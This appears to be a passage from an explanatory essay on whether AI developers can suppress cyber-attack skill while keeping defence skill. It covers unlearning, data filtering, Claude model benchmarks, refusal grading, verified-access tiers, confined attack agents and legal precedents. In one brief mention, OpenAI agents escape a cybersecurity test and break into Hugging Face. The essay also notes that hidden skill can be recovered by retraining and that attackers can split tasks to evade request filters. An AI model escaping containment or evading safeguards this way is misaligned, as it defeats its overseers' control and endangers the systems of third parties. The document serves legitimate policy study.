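A developer who tested only exploit writing, straight after training, would get a score of 15 for all three altered models.

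### Unlearning with random noise

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, is a much easier test. Its cyber part consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help an attacker. An unlearning method does well if the model's score on these questions falls to about 25 per cent, the level expected from random guessing, while its scores on other subjects stay about the same.

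Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model works in layers, each of which turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them to the next. RMU changes those numbers at one layer by training the model to minimise

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is a passage about attacks and y is an ordinary passage. h gives the model's activations during training, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. Training pushes the activations for attack text towards a random vector, which the later layers can't use, and keeps those for ordinary text close to their original values.

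RMU left most general knowledge intact but lowered scores on ordinary computer-security questions. The model had presumably learned about attacks and ordinary security from similar text, so pushing its attack knowledge towards noise also damaged the knowledge it needs to help someone configure a firewall.

### Changing how the model reads a question

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) tried to avoid this damage with a method called LIRA. They first train a classifier to detect, from the numbers inside the model, whether a question calls for attack knowledge. They then train the model's middle layers until the classifier can no longer distinguish these questions from ordinary ones, while penalising any change in how the model responds to ordinary questions. They retrain the classifier to detect any remaining difference, and repeat the cycle. By the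 end, the later layers receive much the same signal for an attack question as for an ordinary one.

The experiments compared LIRA with RMU and with gradient difference, a simpler method that trains the model to do badly on attack answers and well on ordinary ones. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both small open-weight models from 2024. They measured multiple-choice accuracy and cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the correct written answer a lower probability. A method that removes only attack knowledge should raise cross-entropy for attack answers and leave it unchanged for general computing answers. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

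| Model and method | Accuracy on attack questions (points) | Cross-entropy, attack answers | Cross-entropy, general computing answers | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama, LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
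| Llama, gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

On Gemma, RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy slightly more than LIRA did, but LIRA was far better at suppressing correct written answers. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, LIRA's rise of 5.4 makes each word fragment of the correct answer about 220 times less likely on average, while RMU's rise of 1.7 makes it about five times less likely. RMU's answers also often contained nonsense, such as long strings of "of" and "the".

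The gradient difference results show why a multiple-choice score is weak evidence. Gemma became almost incapable of writing the correct answers but still picked them from a list nearly as often as before. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice questions would miss this change, and one who used only the written answers would conclude that the knowledge had gone.

The WMDP questions don't separate attack knowledge from defence knowledge very well. People who checked 128 of them judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One asked which command changes a file's permissions, which any administrator has to know. A model that failed every question would therefore have lost some basic computing knowledge as well.

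Easley and Farquhar allowed for this by working out what a perfectly selective method would score. Gemma began at 58 per cent. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions, it would score about 30 per cent if it still got 58 per cent of the harmless ones right, and 37 per cent if it got all of them right. Gemma did score 37 per cent after LIRA, but this is limited evidence of selectivity because they had set the training to continue until accuracy fell below 38 per cent. RMU's score of about 34 per cent also falls between the two scores for a perfectly selective method.

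LIRA is good evidence that a developer can suppress facts about attacks while leaving related facts about computing mostly intact. It provides little evidence about skill, because nobody asked either model to find a flaw, write a patch or build an exploit. Models this small would probably have failed to build most exploits even before the unlearning.

LIRA might also make a model less useful to a maintainer who asks whether a stranger could get past a new login check. The question resembles an attacker's, and LIRA works by changing how the model interprets such questions. The model might reply fluently without addressing what the maintainer asked, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Tests on general computing questions, where LIRA preserved performance, wouldn't reveal this.

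### Leaving attack material out of the training data

A developer can also filter material about attacks out of the training data. Reflection AI did this for Beam, an open-weight model described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It left out exploit collections, malware source code, and writing about attackers' methods.

Filtering the training data suits open-weight models, which people can run without a provider's filter. It also has an advantage over unlearning, which can leave hidden knowledge that further training brings back. If a model never learned something, anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must teach it from scratch.

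They may not need to teach it, though. Beam can take in a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long books, so a user could paste in an exploit collection and ask the model to work from it. How much this would help depends on whether the filtering removed only facts or also some of the skill needed to use them.

Training meant to remove attack skill probably leaves much of it. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on code, mathematics and science. Reflection AI then trained it further on software engineering and on operating a computer by typed commands. Writing exploits and writing patches both require all of this. Defensive texts also describe attacks. A published patch shows where a flaw was, as the Firefox tests found, but removing patches from the training data would also remove the examples from which a model learns to repair code.

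The report's headline safety figures measure Beam's willingness to carry out requests. Averaged over all types of harm, Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures don't show whether filtering reduced Beam's attack skill, because a model can refuse to write an exploit that it is able to write.

To measure the effect of filtering, a developer would need to train a second model the same way but without the filtering, then have both models attempt the same exploits and repairs. For a model of Beam's size, this would mean repeating most of an enormous training run. A pair of small models would cost much less to train, but both might be unable to write difficult exploits. Comparing them would then not show how filtering affects the skill that matters most.

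### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to reduce attack skill in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't explain the method or say how well it worked, so the only evidence is how the model's scores compare with those of other models. The coding scores below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* and the rest from thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

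| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (ordinary programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, partial exploit only | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 was a much better programmer than Opus 4.6 but no better at reproducing software flaws, the skill CyberGym tests. On programming, it closed about 45 per cent of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it had done the same on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78 per cent, five points more than it did. Anthropic's efforts to reduce its attack skill might explain the difference.

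This estimate depends on taking Opus 4.6's CyberGym score as 74 per cent, but a blog post about Mythos Preview gives it as 67 (harshitrathod, 2026). Starting from 67, the same calculation predicts about 74 per cent for Opus 4.7, which is close to its actual score. The higher figure is the fairer comparison because it was published alongside Opus 4.7's result. But the two scores for Opus 4.6 differ by seven points, which is more than the effect being estimated.

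Even if the reduction is real, it affected the wrong skill. In CyberGym, a model has to trigger a known flaw, which is how a maintainer confirms a report and tests a repair. In the Firefox test, a partial success means gaining some control over the processor, which is closer to an attack. Opus 4.7 achieved this about twice as often as Opus 4.6. A method that separated the skills would have lowered the Firefox scores without lowering the CyberGym score.

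A simpler explanation for the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is that Mythos Preview is generally more capable. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Opus 4.8 scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.7 but wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.7. Perhaps Anthropic had limited Opus 4.7's exploit skill but not Opus 4.8's, or perhaps exploit scores rise steeply once a model reaches about this level of general ability.

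### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the next model in the series, describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the model's weaker exploit writing as deliberate.

The card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. The evaluators switched off the safeguards, so the scores measure skill. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints. It has to find a flaw and take it as far towards an attack as it can. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and CyScenarioBench covers attacks with many stages.

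| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least a partial exploit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but exploited them less often. This is the pattern a developer would want, and it appears on hard tasks. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, and a split as uneven as 4 and 13 would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but the Firefox and ExploitBench results point the same way. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 and says it substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests the company reports.

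Opus 5 also matched Mythos 5 on many general tests and beat it on some, which suggests that its weaker exploits reflect a specific gap and not simply a weaker model. On ExploitGym, another test in which models turn known flaws into attacks, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six, according to thezvi. Perhaps Opus 5 knew as much about exploits but was worse at making progress on one problem for a long time. That weakness would also handicap it in a long investigation of a break-in.

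Another possibility is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have the same kind of skill and differ only in reliability. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an early success takes two steps, a full exploit takes ten, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. The rate of full exploits in the Firefox test then predicts the rate of early successes:

early success rate = (full exploit rate)^(2/10)

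| Model | Predicted rate of at least partial success | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | 88% | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 98% | 90.0% |

The step counts are invented, and the prediction for Mythos 5 is eight points too high. But the prediction for Opus 5 is very close, even though the formula assumes no separate attack skill. So a large gap in full exploits and a small gap in early successes are not enough to show that anyone has separated finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them.

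Leaving out cyber training also didn't keep attack skill low. Opus 5 wrote 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, while Opus 4.8 wrote two. Opus 4.8 is a better comparison than Mythos 5 for judging what a criminal could do with Opus 5, because a criminal cares about the skill Opus 5 has.

Writing exploits is also only one way to attack. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 took over The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder can get a long way without writing a difficult new exploit. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly protected company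 networks once inside. A developer who reduced only a model's skill at writing exploits would leave that ability in place.

Opus 5's ability to find flaws held up very well, but the card includes no test of patching. It reports how often the filter blocks people who are patching flaws or responding to incidents, but this measures the filter, not the model's skill at the work. Opus 5 may be excellent at patching, since its programming scores rose a great deal. But without patching scores for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5, we can't conclude that Opus 5's weaker exploit writing left it just as useful to defenders.

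### Where Mythos Preview's attack skill came from

Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos Preview's attack skill came from general improvements, not explicit training. This makes Anthropic's decision about Opus 5 harder to interpret. Mythos Preview wrote full Firefox exploits in about 72 per cent of attempts, and Opus 5, which had no cyber training, did so in 52 per cent. If neither model was trained to write exploits, the gap must come from something else, such as their size or how long they can keep working on a problem. Anthropic may have given Mythos 5 some cyber training later, but it says Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit development, so any such training probably added little.

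The statement also implies that removing attack skill would weaken defence skill. Repairing the photo viewer and exploiting it both require following a caption through the program, so training that made a model bad at this would make it worse at both. A selective method would have to target knowledge that only the exploit writer needs, such as how to arrange memory so that an overflow does something useful to the attacker.

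Even exploit techniques may be hard to keep from a strong model. Anthropic quotes a commentary on the ExploitBench results that describes Mythos carrying out a technique for which there was no public information. If the model worked the technique out from an understanding of how V8 manages memory, removing every published exploit from its training data would not have prevented this.

Anthropic's account warrants caution because Anthropic built the model and has not published a comparison that isolates the cause. "Not explicitly trained" also doesn't rule out exploit write-ups in the huge amount of public text used to train such models. If the text included them, general training may have taught the model to use attack knowledge it already had, and filtering would help more than the statement suggests. Opus 5 gives the statement some support, because its exploit scores also rose sharply without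 cyber training. But Opus 5 was also trained on public internet text, so its scores can't show how a model would perform if its developer had filtered that text thoroughly.

### Does training on one skill improve the other?

Both Anthropic's statement and the Opus results concern models that improved at many things at once. Researchers could test the question more directly by training copies of one model on different work. One copy would practise writing patches, another would practise writing exploits, and a third would spend the same amount of time on ordinary programming. Researchers would then test all three on flaws that none had practised on.

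The copy that practised ordinary programming provides a baseline. Let E be a copy's score on exploits. The transfer from patching to exploiting is

transfer = (E after patch training − E after ordinary training) ÷ (E after exploit training − E after ordinary training)

In an invented example, the exploit scores are 20 per cent after ordinary training, 26 per cent after patch training and 50 per cent after exploit training. The transfer is then 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2, which means that patch training improves attacking a fifth as much as exploit training does. A figure near 0 would mean that a developer could train a model to repair flaws without making it much better at attacks, and a figure near 1 would mean that patch training improved attacking almost as much as exploit training.

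The formula for transfer in the other direction uses patching scores in place of exploit scores and swaps the two kinds of training. The two results may differ. A programmer can often repair an overflow without knowing how to get past the operating system's protections, so patch practice may teach little about exploits. An exploit writer learns which partial repairs an attacker can still get past, which may help a great deal in writing patches. *P2Patch* found a similar benefit without any extra training, as an AI wrote better patches when a second agent attacked them.

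If skill transfers mostly from exploits to patches, a developer who avoids exploit training keeps the model safer but gives up some patching skill. That result would also matter to anyone who wants to train attack agents on purpose and use them for defence. If little skill transfers in either direction, a developer loses little by training only on defence work. The Opus 5 results can't show which is true because they don't include patching scores.

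### Will the skill stay gone?

Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA does not stop misuse by an attacker who can train the model further, and that they can't guarantee it fully removes the dangerous knowledge rather than just leaving the model unable to express it. RMU also works by disrupting the numbers inside the model, which doesn't by itself erase what the other layers have learned.

A researcher could check whether training removed facts from a model or only hid them by splitting those facts into two halves and retraining the model on one. If the model can then also answer questions about the other half, those facts must have stayed in its parameters. If it improves only on the half used for retraining, the original training probably did remove the facts. The same test would work for skills. A researcher could retrain the model on exploits for one kind of flaw and see whether its ability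 to exploit other kinds came back.

Results like these matter most for open-weight models. A criminal can download one and spend days retraining it in private, and hidden skill would then be easy to recover. Filtering the data, as Reflection AI did, should resist this better, but the criminal could train the model on exploit collections still available elsewhere. That takes longer than uncovering hidden knowledge. How much longer depends on the model's existing programming ability, which developers keep improving.

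Hiding the skill may be enough if people can use the model only through its provider. Users can't retrain the model without the provider's permission, and the provider can check what they train it on. The protection would last until somebody stole the parameters or the provider trained a successor. Opus 4.8 wrote several times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.7, despite whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 wrote about six times as many as Opus 4.8.

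## Can rules on content, user or place separate attack from defence?

If training can't cleanly remove attack skill, a developer can leave the skill in the model and restrict its use based on what the user requests, who the user is, or where the model runs. Any such rule has to let defenders do work that it stops criminals from doing, even when both make the same request.

### Grading the request

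In February 2026, Linder and colleagues published Irregular's framework for deciding which requests a model should refuse. Security experts wrote sample requests and graded them. They then looked for pairs with the same grades that seemed to deserve different answers, and used these to revise the grading. They ended up with five dimensions:

- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack's work that the model would do.
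- Offensive risk is the harm the attack could cause. Delaying a hospital's switch to emergency power is at the top of the scale.
- Technical complexity is the expertise the answer demonstrates, from a novice's to that of someone with more than ten years' experience.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the user's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest people ask for something similar.

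Contribution and risk describe the harm an answer could do, while benefit and frequency describe its value to defenders. Complexity affects both, because neither a criminal nor a defender gains much from an answer they could find with a web search.

The extra dimensions separate requests that ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods, puts under the same technique. Two such requests ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common among honest users, so a developer could refuse it and still answer the Windows one.

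As Linder and colleagues' code scan grows into an attack, it changes on the other dimensions too. The contribution grades in the table are theirs, but the last column is one plausible reading of their other definitions.

| Request about a private codebase | Contribution to an attack | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Find syntax errors | Almost none | Little effect on security either way |
| Find common security flaws | Minimal | High defensive benefit, and developers often ask for it |
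| Find the flaws and write exploits for them | Meaningful | More risk and complexity. Penetration testers benefit, but fewer honest users ask |
| Do all that, then find targets on the internet and attack them | Full or nearly full | Many possible victims, and hardly any defender needs it |

A developer still has to decide which grades to refuse. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies without recommending any. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would probably allow the search for common flaws and rule out both requests that involve exploits. Taken literally, it would also rule out the syntax check, which does little for security, so a provider would have to apply the policy only to requests about security.

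The strictest policy also refuses a request to review a company's DNS settings, which direct visitors to the right server, and to add protections against forgery. The experts said this contributed almost nothing to an attack, but they rated its risk as medium. The most permissive policy answers the request, but it also helps a user who wants a network monitor to stop raising alerts about transfers to certain addresses outside business hours. That user could be an administrator running nightly backups or a thief copying files out unnoticed.

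The framework ignores what users say about their purpose because a provider usually can't check it. A rare request is only a weak sign of bad intent, because administrators do some legitimate jobs only once a year. Ignoring the stated purpose makes the model's answers more consistent, and users gain nothing by lying about it. But a penetration tester's exploit gets the same grade as a criminal's, so the developer must allow both or refuse both, and the strictest models in CyberDualEval refused both.

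An attacker can also split a task into parts that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues accept that grading single requests can't prevent this, and say that providers need to look for patterns across requests as well. The framework also doesn't include a way to grade requests automatically. Even the experts disagreed about some grades, such as how much expertise it takes to extract data from a file where Windows networks keep password records.

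### What a patch gives away

A rule on content can also allow work that helps attackers. Publishing a patch is clearly defence work, but an attacker can use the patch to find the flaw it fixes, as the Firefox tests showed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues presented a system that automatically derived attacks from patches.

The photo viewer can illustrate the method. The repaired version has a new line that rejects captions longer than 100 characters. An attacker who compares the two versions can see this line and look for an input x that meets two conditions:

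x reaches the new check, and the new check rejects x

The old version lacks this check, so it accepts x and goes wrong. For the viewer, x can be any picture with a caption longer than 100 characters.

In a large program, an input may have to satisfy many other conditions before it reaches the check. Brumley and colleagues' system turned these conditions into a formula and produced the input with a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. It worked on five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update, and often took only minutes. The method needed the patch to add a check, and some of the inputs it produced only crashed the program.

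The language model Claude Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first Firefox exploit, while the organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully repair flaws on CISA's list. An attacker who could match the model's pace would have a working exploit for nearly all of that time. Most criminals can't use Mythos Preview without its safeguards, and browsers usually update faster than other software, but the gap is very large.

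Brumley and colleagues suggested sending out encrypted patches and releasing the key once most computers had a copy. This would help users who install updates promptly, but would do little for organisations that postpone installation or for open-source projects that publish the repaired code before the finished update, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

A rule that blocked everything useful to an attacker would also have to block patches and many security analyses, since whoever repairs a flaw has to know where it is. Flaws would then remain for anyone who found them independently, so the rule would probably do more harm than good.

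### Checking the user

A provider can look at the user instead. Verified access is a form of differential access, which means arranging access so that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. There are three broad strategies, each suited to a different level of risk:

- Promote access. The developer releases the model widely and may also offer defenders training or money to use it. This suits models that add little to what criminals can already do.
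- Manage access. The developer offers several tiers and checks users more thoroughly before giving them more powerful tools.
- Deny by default. Only a few chosen defenders can use the model. The developer might even keep the model to itself and run test attacks on behalf of other organisations.

The choice of who gets access also depends on how safely a defender could use the model and how many other people rely on that defender. A company that makes an operating system is an obvious candidate because it probably has staff who can protect the account, and each flaw it repairs protects millions of people. A school may need help more urgently but find it harder to stop someone stealing its access. If developers refuse the school for that reason, it may face attackers who have obtained a similar model elsewhere.

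OpenAI and Anthropic both manage access in tiers. The table shows the tiers as of late 2026. The entries for OpenAI come from its guide to the Daybreak scheme, and the others come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, ranking flaws, checking patches |
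| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security tests and controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, ranking and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers |

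### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The programme offered individuals an automated identity check and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work, and in August it introduced the Blue and Red tiers. Many defenders faced high refusal rates at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

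To join Blue, an individual needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key for logging in. Approval reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It normally doesn't on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.1 Terra, which all refused every proof of concept in CyberDualEval. The newer GPT-6.2 models also keep their standard safeguards under Blue. Blue users can get fewer refusals on Astra and the 6.1 models if their organisation also has Red approval.

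These rules leave a gap for people who maintain open-source software alone. OpenAI lists proof-of-concept exploit development as Red work, but individuals can't apply for Red. The guide doesn't state whether Blue covers writing a test file that only crashes a program. A lone maintainer can use Blue to check a patch, but may have to write the test file without AI help or use another company's model.

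### Anthropic's scheme

Anthropic began with two separate programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting the model at first, and contrasted this with OpenAI's wider approach. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported that the original Cyber Verification Program invited security professionals to apply to use Claude Opus 4.7 for work such as penetration testing.

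Anthropic merged the two on 6 October. All three tiers now include recent Mythos models, so a lone maintainer who joins Defense Access can use one to confirm flaws. Individuals must show government photo identification, and organisations must give their registration details and describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more proof. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have registered at least a year earlier, employ two testers with recognised certificates and provide evidence of recent work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Applicants for either upper tier must use phishing-resistant login, carry out background checks and control their employees' devices. These precautions matter because anyone who steals an approved account may also gain its extra abilities.

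Some uses remain prohibited at every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working. A hospital that wanted to test whether its appointment system could survive one would apparently have to use other tools. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block permitted work.

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Companies therefore need to apply before an attack, just as they would need to prepare a substitute model beforehand.

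### Who remains outside

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning down an organisation, including that Anthropic cannot confirm its identity or thinks a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. This could put foreign power companies at a disadvantage, although Anthropic says it is working to admit more organisations abroad.

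Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, unless they are exempt. That may be difficult during a break-in, when logs can contain stolen passwords or patients' details. Hugging Face valued its open-weight model partly because such data stayed on its own machines.

Small companies often rely on outside security firms. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf, but each service needs separate approval and the client may see only finished work. OpenAI doesn't let firms extend ordinary Daybreak access to customers and directs them to a partner programme instead.

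Outside the verification programme, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

The invented trial figures used earlier for filters give a rough idea of what imperfect checks could cost. With a filter on attackers only, the average loss was £80,000. If a verification scheme exempts 70 per cent of defenders and no attackers, the loss rises to £83,600 because the other 30 per cent of defenders still work with the filter. If the scheme also exempts one attacker in ten, the loss rises to about £85,700. Excluding defenders adds more to the loss than admitting attackers in this example, but only because every attacker does the same average harm. A single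 skilled group with approved access could reverse the result.

### What verified defenders have found

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source software up to October.

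Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that those partner figures come from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches have been released. If each patch repaired one flaw, that would be about 7 per cent of the total. Anthropic estimates that the true number of flaws found is at least five times higher, but it also sells the model.

A less favourable count appears to cover a different set of findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that by November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck did the count, according to Poireault's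 *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck is itself a security company, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet marked as fixed.

Both counts suggest that defenders with special access find flaws much faster than anyone repairs them, though neither shows how many break-ins the programme has prevented or what the partners would have found with a restricted model. Working exploits might make it easier to decide which flaws to fix first, but they won't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix them.

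### Keeping attack agents in one place

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues proposed a stricter separation in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026). They think refusals, filters and access checks will fail against criminals who run open-weight models or train their own. They therefore argue that defenders should build strong attack agents but confine them to audited cyber ranges.

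Under the proposal, developers would test each version of an attack agent and decide where it may run based on its skill. The agent would work in a cyber range, a faithful copy of a real system that is cut off from the internet and keeps tamper-evident records of everything the agent does. Developers would then turn its successful attacks into patches and tests, and use its records to train or supervise separate defence-only agents. These would detect attacks, find their causes and repair the damage, and developers could release them to the public.

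A range is useful only if it contains the agents working in it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Zhuo and colleagues ask for strict isolation and as few permissions as possible, but someone has to test whether those safeguards hold against an agent trained to defeat them.

Outputs that leave the range can also help attackers. Patches may reveal the flaws they repair, and tests often contain the inputs that trigger those flaws.

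The defence-only agent has more trouble with a new attack. Suppose an attack agent finds the flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that could unpack files outside the intended folder. The range produces the 2016 patch and a test that replays the attack. A defence-only agent installs the patch, and the test passes. Later, a criminal sends an archive that writes to the neighbouring "photos2" folder, and the patch doesn't stop it.

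The agent could still notice a file in an unexpected place, disconnect the machine, restore a backup and report the case. Restricted permissions would also limit the damage. But to repair the check properly, the agent would need attack reasoning to work out why the new archive got past it and which other names would too. If the agent can't do this, it has to send the case back to the range and wait.

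The agent's overall success rate could depend heavily on how many attacks are new. Suppose, for illustration, that it stops 90 per cent of attacks like those from the range and 40 per cent of new ones. If one attack in five is new, it stops 80 per cent overall. If attackers learn which attacks fail and switch entirely to new ones, the figure falls to 40 per cent. Running attack agents continuously would help, but only if they found new attacks before criminals did.

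Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may change in ways current models can't handle, though they raise this as a difficulty in training attack agents. They report no test of a defence-only agent. They say such an agent would find the root cause of an attack, so it would need some attack reasoning anyway. The proposal mainly removes the agent's ability to carry out attacks, so it separates actions better than it separates reasoning. That makes it more practical, since the agent could study the strange archive without being able to send one to anybody.

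### Two laws that needed exceptions

Governments restricted work on getting past safeguards long before AI models could do it. In two cases they had to make exceptions for defenders.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. It also bans trade in tools made for this purpose. Copyright covers software too, so the ban could apply to a researcher who got past a lock in a car's software to look for flaws.

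Congress foresaw some of this and included exceptions for encryption research and security testing. But the testing exception requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer, and researchers weren't sure how far it protected them. In 2005, Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found flaws in the copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the Act, which left people who had played the discs exposed.

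The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions every three years. In 2015, the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, and in 2018 removed the limits on device type. The research must be for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw. Researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, and must take care to avoid harming anyone. The Librarian has no power to lift the ban on trading in tools, so a researcher may be allowed to get past a lock but still face legal risk for sharing the program that does it.

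The other precedent comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The definition covers software that avoids detection or defeats protections to take or change data, or to run instructions supplied from outside. Members agreed to control the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

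That knowledge could include an ordinary report of a flaw. A researcher might need an export licence before explaining to a company in another country how to exploit its product. Incident responders might need one before sending a foreign colleague their analysis of an attack. When the United States proposed its own version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. The US government went back to the other members to negotiate changes.

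In 2017, the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Both exemptions apply only if the information goes to people or organisations responsible for repairing the flaw, dealing with the incident or coordinating that work. A researcher can therefore send a proof of concept to a foreign maintainer without a licence, but may need one to send the same knowledge to a surveillance company.

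Both sets of exceptions depend on permission, purpose or recipient because the technical content can be identical for attack and defence. A court or licensing official can examine contracts and emails, sometimes months later, but a provider's filter has to allow or block a request almost immediately, usually based on the conversation alone. Legal penalties also give companies a reason to tell the truth about their purpose, while an anonymous user risks little more than losing an account.

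AI providers could still borrow the idea of judging a disclosure by its recipient. A model might send a crash file to a project's private address for security reports without showing it to the user who asked it to look for flaws. The maintainers could then confirm the flaw and test their repair, and a criminal posing as a researcher would gain much less. The provider would have to prevent a flood of bad reports like those that curl received. The method also wouldn't help penetration testers or incident responders, who need to see the attack themselves.

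## Can an AI reason about attacks on every safeguard but its own?

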